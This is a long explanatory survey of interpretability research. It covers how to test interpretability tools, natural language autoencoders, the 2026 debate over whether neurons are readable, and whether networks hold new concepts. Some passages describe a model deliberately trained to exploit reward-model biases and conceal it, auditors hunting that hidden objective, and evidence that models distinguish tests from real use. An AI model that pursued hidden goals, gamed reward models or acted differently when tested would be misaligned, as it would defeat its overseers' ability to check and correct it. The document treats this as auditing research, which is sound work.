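A tool that wins such a comparison is useful for that task, even if the explanation behind it is false. Outsiders can run the easier half of the comparison on a closed model, because they only need to question the model and read its answers. If a company publishes the task and its score, they can find out whether the company needed to look inside the model.

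### Predict what an intervention will do

A researcher who understands a feature should be able to predict the effect of suppressing it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner showed that the usual labels are a poor guide to these effects. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that seemed to mean "green". Similar passages activated them, and both made green-related words more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

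The researchers could tell the two features apart by which later features they fed into. The one that mattered fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. If that was its role, suppressing it should change the answer to a question about hex codes. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

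They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, which didn't know which one it was, ranked the candidates from most to least likely. The score was

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

so first place scores 0, last place scores 1, and guessing averages 0.5.

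| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages, plus words it makes more likely | 0.446 |
| Those passages, plus later features it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, guessing would put the right feature in third place on average. With the information researchers normally use to label a feature, the score was 0.457, which corresponds to an average place of 2.8 and is barely better than guessing. The extra information helped modestly, giving a score of 0.355, or an average place of 2.4. The researchers had picked features that were hard to tell apart, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat such posts like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

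In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) value interventions because the test is separate from the explanation. If the explanation in the Dallas example had been wrong, the researchers would probably have predicted an answer that the model didn't give.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the features are the network's own units. Korznikov's partly random autoencoders were as good as trained ones at edits such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Suppressing a feature requires access to the weights, but outsiders can still check predictions about ordinary prompts, like the one about long lists of brackets.

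### Plant an answer and see who finds it

Researchers can also test a method on data for which they know the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data by mixing 3,200 known features into a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed almost all the rare ones.

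Researchers can also plant a flaw in a language model. In 2025, Marks and others ran an auditing game in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, which are systems that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted it:

1. They trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor.
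2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Someone who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found only a symptom, and to win they must discover that the model is exploiting known biases in reward models.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools had helped auditors win this game before, but only by leading them to the training data behind the behaviour. In a real case, that data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran a 2026 benchmark in which the auditor couldn't search the training data. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated a flawed version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even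 when it had other interpretability tools.

That is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. It also had help that a real auditor might not have, because the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them. The autoencoders also gave no benefit when the agent could search the text collection containing the invented documents, because the agent found them almost immediately.

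Success in such a game shows that a method can find one kind of planted flaw, and roughly how often. It doesn't show how often the method would find flaws that nobody planted, or how often an auditor would report a sinister motive in a harmless model. Outsiders can run their own games by planting flaws in open models. With a closed model, they can only prompt it unless the company gives them more access.

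### From activations to text and back

The agent's best tool was a natural language autoencoder, which uses two more copies of the model under study. It works like this:

1. The researchers record an activation h while the original model reads some text.
2. The first copy, called the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
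4. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always producing the average activation scores 0. Anthropic's versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

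A description can score well without being true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To deal with this, Anthropic's researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from how it wrote after this first stage.

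Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Similarly, you can find a book by its shelf mark without learning its argument.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which outside researchers used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5-7B, but had Claude write false summaries for the first stage. After training, this version scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of the false-summary version's claims about the text were wrong. Only 7.6% of the normal version's claims were right, down from 21% before the main training.

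The false descriptions probably worked because they still contained useful clues. Claude almost always quoted the last word correctly, even when it invented everything else. When the researchers trained another version only on the part of each summary about the last word, it scored 0.67.

The researchers used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained on a small collection of text. They note that Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% about named people or things, and 24% about details. That version was far more truthful than the researchers' normal version, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. More training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tested improved early on, but some later got worse while reconstruction kept improving.

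Claims about what a model is "thinking" are much harder to check than claims about the original text, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and then try to confirm them in other ways. Their most convincing case began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, as if the model had decided that the user was really a foreign speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. This is strong evidence because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions are right.

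The evidence is weaker for the claim that a model knows it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, the descriptions suggested such awareness in 26% of cases, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations. The figures tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would behave in the same way. The experiments show that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that it amounts to a belief about being tested.

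### Let someone else repeat it

The easiest way to repeat a result is to run the same method again. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports runs that differed only in the random numbers used to set an autoencoder's starting weights. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features from the open model Llama 3 8B were shared across runs. If the method identified a network's true parts, the runs should agree much more than that.

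In a stronger test, another group builds its own version of the tool and tries it where researchers already know part of the answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that work together to suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire trained its own transcoders, drew a circuit-tracing graph for the prompt, and compared the graph's features with those neurons.

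The match was partial. Many influential features concerned larger numbers, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But the top feature for one of the likely answers mostly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third, fairly influential feature promoted smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

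Goodfire isn't sure why the two accounts differ. It chose its features using one prompt and measured each feature's effect in isolation, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many prompts. Goodfire also hand-picked the features it described in detail, and its analysis didn't include interventions on GPT-2. The work therefore supports the claim that outsiders can build the tool and use it to find relevant features. It does not confirm that the resulting graph shows the model's actual method, and it can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude.

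Published code makes this kind of work much easier. Anthropic released code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models, and within months outsiders had used the code to find the problem with false summaries. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the University of Southern Denmark, reports that the tools still worked on lightly retrained versions of a model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest one. Slava Chalnev had also independently developed a very similar method, which makes it less likely that the basic result depends on something peculiar to Anthropic's setup.

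For a finding about a closed model's internals, outsiders still have to decide how far to trust the company.

### A short checklist

Someone reading about a new interpretability result can ask:

- Does the method do clearly worse on a network with random weights?
- Could someone have got the same answer by reading the transcript, questioning the model or training a probe?
- Did the researchers predict the effect of an intervention before they tried it, and did they report the failures?
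- How often has the method found a planted answer, and how often does it raise a false alarm?
- Do the same features or circuits appear when the researchers run the method again?
- Has another group repeated the finding itself, or only used the same method on a different model?

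## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are already readable

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay from October 2026, makes the most prominent recent claim that networks are easier to understand than people thought. He argues that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. They thought networks were tangled, so they trained sparse autoencoders to untangle them and studied the autoencoders instead. He now thinks researchers mostly misread the evidence of tangling and can study neurons directly. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

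Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. At OpenAI he pioneered ways of probing individual neurons, and he was long pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, according to *Media Monitor*. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire.

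### Cats, cars and V shapes

The essay begins with neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the older explanation that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". Under that explanation, knowing that a neuron responds to cats barely helps you predict what else it responds to.

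Researchers had studied such neurons partly by having a program adjust an image until the neuron was as active as possible. Cammarata thinks these images misled them, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The network's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur that weren't needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team made the program stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what lowered the neuron's output as well as what raised it.

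The team concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the tapered fronts of cars and V-shaped sprays from fireboats all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces push its activation in the opposite direction. This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers images that no one would have predicted from the old label. Anyone with the network can also test it easily by showing it new V shapes and circles and checking whether the neuron's activation rises or falls.

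The essay's other reinterpretation matters more for the theory of superposition. In 2020 Cammarata, Chris Olah and others published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination. Leiphone reports that his team used AI agents to trace and cut the connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs had dominated the earlier images because the training data contained far more dogs than cars.

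Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. If he is right, the best-known example of superposition in a real image network is not valid. The tiny networks that Elhage and colleagues trained still show that superposition can arise.

### A readable version of InceptionV1

InceptionV1's last layer had been the hardest to read, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the network's architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary changes that engineers have adopted since InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn. He finds 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer easily interpretable, and calls the retrained network the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.

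He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a network with too few neurons combines unrelated things in the same neuron.

Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one of the earlier layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One, for example, did the work of ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle.

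The ten-neuron test is less decisive than it looks, because the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that those neurons would mix unrelated features. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features overlapped only when they were rare. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so superposition may offer little benefit in a layer that detects them. A better test would shrink a layer whose features are rare and unrelated.

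The retrained InceptionV1 doesn't show that existing networks are readable either, since Cammarata had to build a new one. But it does suggest that making a network readable may take little extra compute. OpenAI's sparse language models took far more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, whereas engineers had already adopted the changes Cammarata used because they made networks learn better. It is unclear how far this extends to language models, which do much more than sort photographs into categories.

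Some evidence from image networks counts against Cammarata's claim. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) studied AlexNet, an even older network, and found that explanations based on neurons were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is also badly designed, but then his claim would apply only to well-designed networks.

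### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to respond to new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

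He has watched neurons grow this way during training, and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He even retrained InceptionV1 with its original, faulty design and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they were expanding into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

The danger is that people can connect almost anything to anything else in enough steps. Leiphone describes a neuron whose responses start with yellow rapeseed flowers, spread to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually include broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but a reader might have found an equally reasonable path from rapeseed to taxis or tennis balls.

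Records from training help, because a path that researchers watched a neuron follow is much better evidence than one they thought of afterwards. A simple control would help more, in which researchers pair concepts from different neurons at random, mix these pairs with real ones, and ask people or AI models which pairs are sensibly connected. If the random pairs were judged sensible nearly as often as the real ones, the explanation would be too flexible to mean much.

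Even a true history of a neuron may not let researchers predict what else it responds to. Few people who knew that a neuron detects "iy" would have expected it to respond to "do it yourself". The offshoots make a neuron less arbitrary, but researchers still have to find them one by one.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models multiply two numbers together, so their output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata treats these two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

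These percentages are for poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

The figures are still far higher than earlier ones. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and standard of success have all changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

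Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is imprecise. It depends on the layer, on what counts as "one thing", and above all on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but he notes that these samples are small. He included an overall number because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one, but he doesn't want people to rely on it too heavily.

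His team's tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It sometimes reported that the *Titanic* neuron had unrelated jobs when the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat", because the tool had looked only at the preceding text. Correcting such mistakes would raise the 90%, but a researcher who expects a neuron's jobs to be related will look harder for mistakes that lower the figure than for ones that inflate it. Using graders who don't know which answer supports the hypothesis would avoid that problem.

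### Goodfire's measurements

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and four colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many groups of neurons called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They considered three ways neurons might have proved hopeless to interpret. Single neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

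They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on the rest of the network came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

A small rise in loss can mean a larger drop in ability, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about sparse autoencoders and suggested measuring the damage by how much less computing power someone would need to train an equally good model. Suppose, as a made-up example, that no model can get its loss below 1.7, and that each tenfold increase in training computation removes 30% of the remaining gap. A 2.9% increase would raise a model's loss from 2.0 to about 2.06, making it only as good as a model trained with about a third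 of the computation. Bushnaq estimated much greater damage from inserting a sparse autoencoder, which made models only as good as ones trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation.

The 7.8% also excludes neurons in the model's "shared expert", which is always on and which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons too, the share kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

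To find out what each neuron does, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove its strong activations and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Two activations can belong to the same mode even if the texts look unrelated, as long as the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One Colorado neuron, for instance, had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

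Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
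- **Writing new text.** The agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison and strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages, and a judge using the description is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495, so only about one in six of its picks would be right. A harder test would use passages that closely resemble the ones that activate the neuron but don't quite fit the description.

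The result from the newly written text is the most convincing of the three. An agent can't beat the strongest example in 10 billion tokens just by restating that example's topic, so its description must capture something that activates the neuron, though it could miss other things that also do.

Tigges and colleagues also include baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. The margin between the two is central to the dispute, because good description scores alone don't show that neurons are special. Heap and colleagues got good scores from random networks too. If random directions had equally few modes and equally accurate descriptions, the results would be due to the describing agents. A large gap would support the claim that the network uses neurons as units.

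### What other groups found

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In January, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that MLP neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They used this to trace circuits through neurons without training a second network.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examined two other reasons researchers had abandoned neurons. One was that a concept's representation seemed to change between layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other was that models seem to spread a fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact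 can be spread out and still be readable.

Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons for practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

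Those results support a modest version of Cammarata's claim. Neurons are useful, are already part of the model, and need no labelled examples. But when labels are available, a simple classifier usually still detects harmful text better, much as linear probes beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's experiment.

The most direct challenge so far is inneratom-ai's study of 23 open models, which found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The number per token reached about 286,000 in the largest Gemma 3 model. It rose roughly sixfold from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model tested, and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite family. As models grow, individual neurons could become easier to interpret while each answer takes longer to explain.

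The same study found that some of the neurons' apparent cleanness may come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the tokens with a standard sorting algorithm instead. The researchers have not yet run this comparison on the model Goodfire used, where the router depends much less on which token it receives.

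### The objections

Three well-known researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives their views:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post amounted to little more than a hunch, and that it made none of the underlying problems easier.
- Hilton put researchers' understanding of the top models' inner workings below 0.01%, and thought the post gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
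- Nanda found the work interesting, but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

All three responded before Goodfire published its measurements. The paper partly answers Potts's complaint about a hunch, because it reports experiments that others can repeat on an open model, but it does less to address his complaint about the underlying problems. Nanda's verdict is consistent with his team's reasons for leaving ambitious interpretability a year earlier. Readable neurons would remove the need for sparse autoencoders, whose errors were one of those reasons. But networks would still compensate when researchers switched parts off, and models would still work over many steps and use other software.

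Cammarata concedes part of this. According to the same summary, he told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He also said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another objection concerns the text on which researchers test neurons. testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that people wanted interpretability mainly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A theory that explains ordinary text might fail exactly there. The post asks what Goodfire's collection of text contained and suggests trying:

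- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly invented process
- gibberish
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and malicious prompts

This is a strong objection, because Tigges and colleagues get their best results where neurons fire strongly, and unusual prompts may not work through the same strong activations. The agents' success at writing extreme examples is a partial answer, since those passages went beyond anything in the collection. But the agents already had a description of the neuron they were trying to activate, whereas someone investigating a jailbreak doesn't know in advance which neurons matter.

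### From neurons to whole computations

Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons, while Hilton's figure is about a model's inner workings as a whole. A researcher who can label most neurons may still not know how they combine to produce an answer.

Language models also have parts other than neurons, and the MLP neurons that Cammarata and Tigges describe can't explain why attention moves information from one place in the text to another. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects no single tool to be enough, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already, but thinks attention will need a method that breaks up the weights. He expects the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to, to need another method.

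Readable neurons don't disprove superposition. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, and a language model has many more neurons than the stream has dimensions. The directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, so even readable neurons may interfere with each other once their outputs are added together.

The estimates of 90% and 0.01% could both be sincere. In a model with a million neurons, each with 100 connections that matter, researchers might have labelled 900,000 neurons and explained how 10,000 connections contribute to the model's answers. They would then understand 90% of the neurons but only 0.01% of the 100 million connections.

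The same gap can appear without counting connections. Suppose an answer depends on 88 neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they understand all 88 is 0.9⁸⁸, or about 0.01%. At 97% per neuron, it is about 7%. Researchers may not need to understand every neuron to predict an answer, so these figures are not estimates of how often their predictions would be right.

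Hilton's organisation, ARC, uses an even stricter standard, since it wants to account for a network's accuracy from its weights alone. A label such as "Colorado" falls far short of this because it doesn't specify how strongly the neuron will fire on a new sentence, or what the model will do as a result. By ARC's standard, researchers could label every neuron in a large model and still understand very little of it.

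Which figure is more useful depends on the task. Someone building a quick detector for text about weapons needs a readable neuron and can ignore most of the model. Ruling out deception requires knowing how the parts work together, so Hilton's figure is more useful for that purpose, though neither man's number is precise.

### Results that would settle it

A blind test should settle fairly easily whether most neurons are readable. Researchers outside Goodfire could take a random sample of neurons from several open models and mix in random directions and neurons from untrained networks as controls. Graders who didn't know which was which would describe each one and predict when it would fire, on ordinary text and on the unusual kinds that testingthewaters lists. Cammarata's claim would remain credible if real neurons scored far better than the controls and their scores didn't drop much on unusual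 text, but it would be in serious doubt if random directions scored nearly as well. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure.

The claim about whole computations needs harder tests. One is to replace many neurons' activations at once with activations predicted from written descriptions, first in one layer and then in several. Tigges and colleagues' 73% is for neurons taken one at a time, and small errors could build up through the layers. Bushnaq suggests measuring how much ability the model keeps in terms of training computation. If it kept most of its ability with every layer replaced, Hilton's 0.01% would be very hard to defend. If it stopped working after two or three layers were replaced, most neurons might still be readable, but the descriptions would be missing much of what makes the model work.

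Researchers could also use neurons to predict a surprising mistake before anyone runs the model, as OpenAI's researchers did with long lists of brackets. To be convincing, they would have to do this in an ordinary large model, for many behaviours chosen by someone else, and predict them better than a person who had only read the prompts.

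## Whether networks contain concepts new to the science of mind

Cammarata and his colleagues labelled neurons with ideas like "V shapes", "the *Titanic*" and "Colorado", which people had long before anyone trained a neural network. Researchers could label every neuron in a model this way and learn a lot about the model without changing how anyone understands thought. Some people think a network that can hold a conversation might also contain ideas about how minds work that psychologists and AI researchers never had. Researchers who only ever find familiar ideas may be missing the most important part.

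The ideas in question are scientific abstractions, concepts that let scientists describe and predict many cases without their details, as "gene" and "temperature" do. Research on networks could affect them to three degrees:

- Researchers find a known concept inside a network, such as sadness or the past tense. They learn something about the network, but the concept stays as it was.
- They find a known method in an unexpected place or combination, such as trigonometry in a network that adds whole numbers. They learn that the method is good for more than they thought.
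- They find a concept that nobody had. Biology changed in this way when people began to think of inheritance as passing on separate units instead of blending the parents.

Whether a finding counts as new depends partly on how specifically someone describes it. Almost everything in a language model is old if the description is as general as "it stores a fact", and everything is new if the description includes the exact weights. A sensible description is general enough to apply to other cases and specific enough to predict something about them.

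### Yudkowsky's market

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, invited people to bet in a Manifold market titled *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. The market resolves YES if, by the end of 2026, anyone has found a pattern inside a language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, an arbitrary date he picked from before the rise of deep learning.

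Yudkowsky started from an experiment on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Researchers claimed to have found where the model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, and they edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edited model could also explain how to get there from Berlin. Yudkowsky objected that AI pioneers could have written the same fact by hand, as `in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)`. He said the researchers had decoded that fact, but not whatever the model does to give directions.

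He rules out several other discoveries in advance:

- map coordinates for places, which video games used long before 2006
- standard statistical methods, such as linear regression and k-nearest-neighbour (which judges a new case by the most similar old ones)
- algorithms that neuroscientists already knew, such as temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between successive predictions

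None of these let a computer invent a good joke or hold a realistic conversation in 2006. Language models can do both, so Yudkowsky infers that they contain something the older methods lacked. The market's NO position is that researchers will keep decoding the simple, old-fashioned steps but none of the steps that produce the new abilities. A note added in 2025 gives "being able to talk like a person" as an example of something nobody can explain.

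Most of the market's wording is about whether a pattern's meaning is new, but its statement of intent is about whether the pattern supports a new ability. It isn't obvious how the market would resolve if researchers explained a new ability with an old idea.

Yudkowsky's personal judgement decides how the market resolves. The price, 26% in a copy from May 2026, therefore combines the chance that someone finds a pattern most researchers consider new with the chance that Yudkowsky then agrees. If traders put each chance at 50%, the price would be about 25%, even though they thought such a discovery was as likely as not.

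### Copying, rotating and counting

In 2022 Anthropic proposed that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Suppose the name "Ada Quill" appears early in a text. One attention head records at each position which word came before it, so the position of "Quill" is marked as preceded by "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the induction head finds the position with that mark and makes "Quill" the likely next word.

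Engineers had used this idea for decades. Lempel and Ziv's 1977 file-compression method replaces repeated text with a pointer to the earlier copy, and a 1984 method predicts each character from what followed the preceding characters when they appeared earlier. An induction head is also close to a nearest-neighbour search, which the market excludes. Anthropic's researchers did discover an abrupt change during training, but that is a fact about how these models learn, not a new kind of representation.

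The network that learned clock arithmetic is a clearer case of a known method in an unexpected place. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3. The network in effect turns each number into an angle, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. Together they make 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, the position of 3. The network holds only the cosines and sines of the angles, and combines them using the identities

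cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

It then scores each possible answer c as cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer. A neighbouring answer is only 30° away and scores 0.87, so the network repeats the calculation with angles that turn at other speeds and adds up the scores. With a second set of angles that turns five times as fast, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.

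These identities go back to ancient astronomy. In the 16th century, before logarithms, astronomers used related formulas to turn multiplications into additions, and the network does the reverse. Few people would have thought of adding whole numbers this way, but nobody needed a new concept to understand the method. Researchers had also trained this small network only to add, so it might not count as a language model under the market's rules. Language models that add by rotating numbers along a helix would count, but the mathematics they use is just as old.

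Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes the third mechanism, which Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to determine when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters are already in the current line. It represents this count as a position on a curve through several dimensions of its activation space. Each feature in a family is active along one stretch of the curve. Attention heads then rotate the curve to compare the current count with the line width, which shows how much room is left for the next word.

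The researchers compared these features to place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Neuroscientists described place cells in 1971, so this idea is also too old to count as new for the market. Using rotation to measure the distance to a boundary is more original, and few people would have guessed it from the model's behaviour. However, it still combines a known kind of code with ordinary geometry.

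### Emotions on a familiar map

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) began with known concepts, in the form of 171 emotion words. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave them a direction for each word. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

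Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for the dimensions along which the 171 directions varied most. One ran from fear to joy and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Another roughly tracked intensity, with a correlation of 0.66. Psychologists had arranged emotions by pleasantness and intensity since at least 1980. The researchers didn't find the match particularly surprising, and thought a much simpler language tool might produce a similar map from the same stories.

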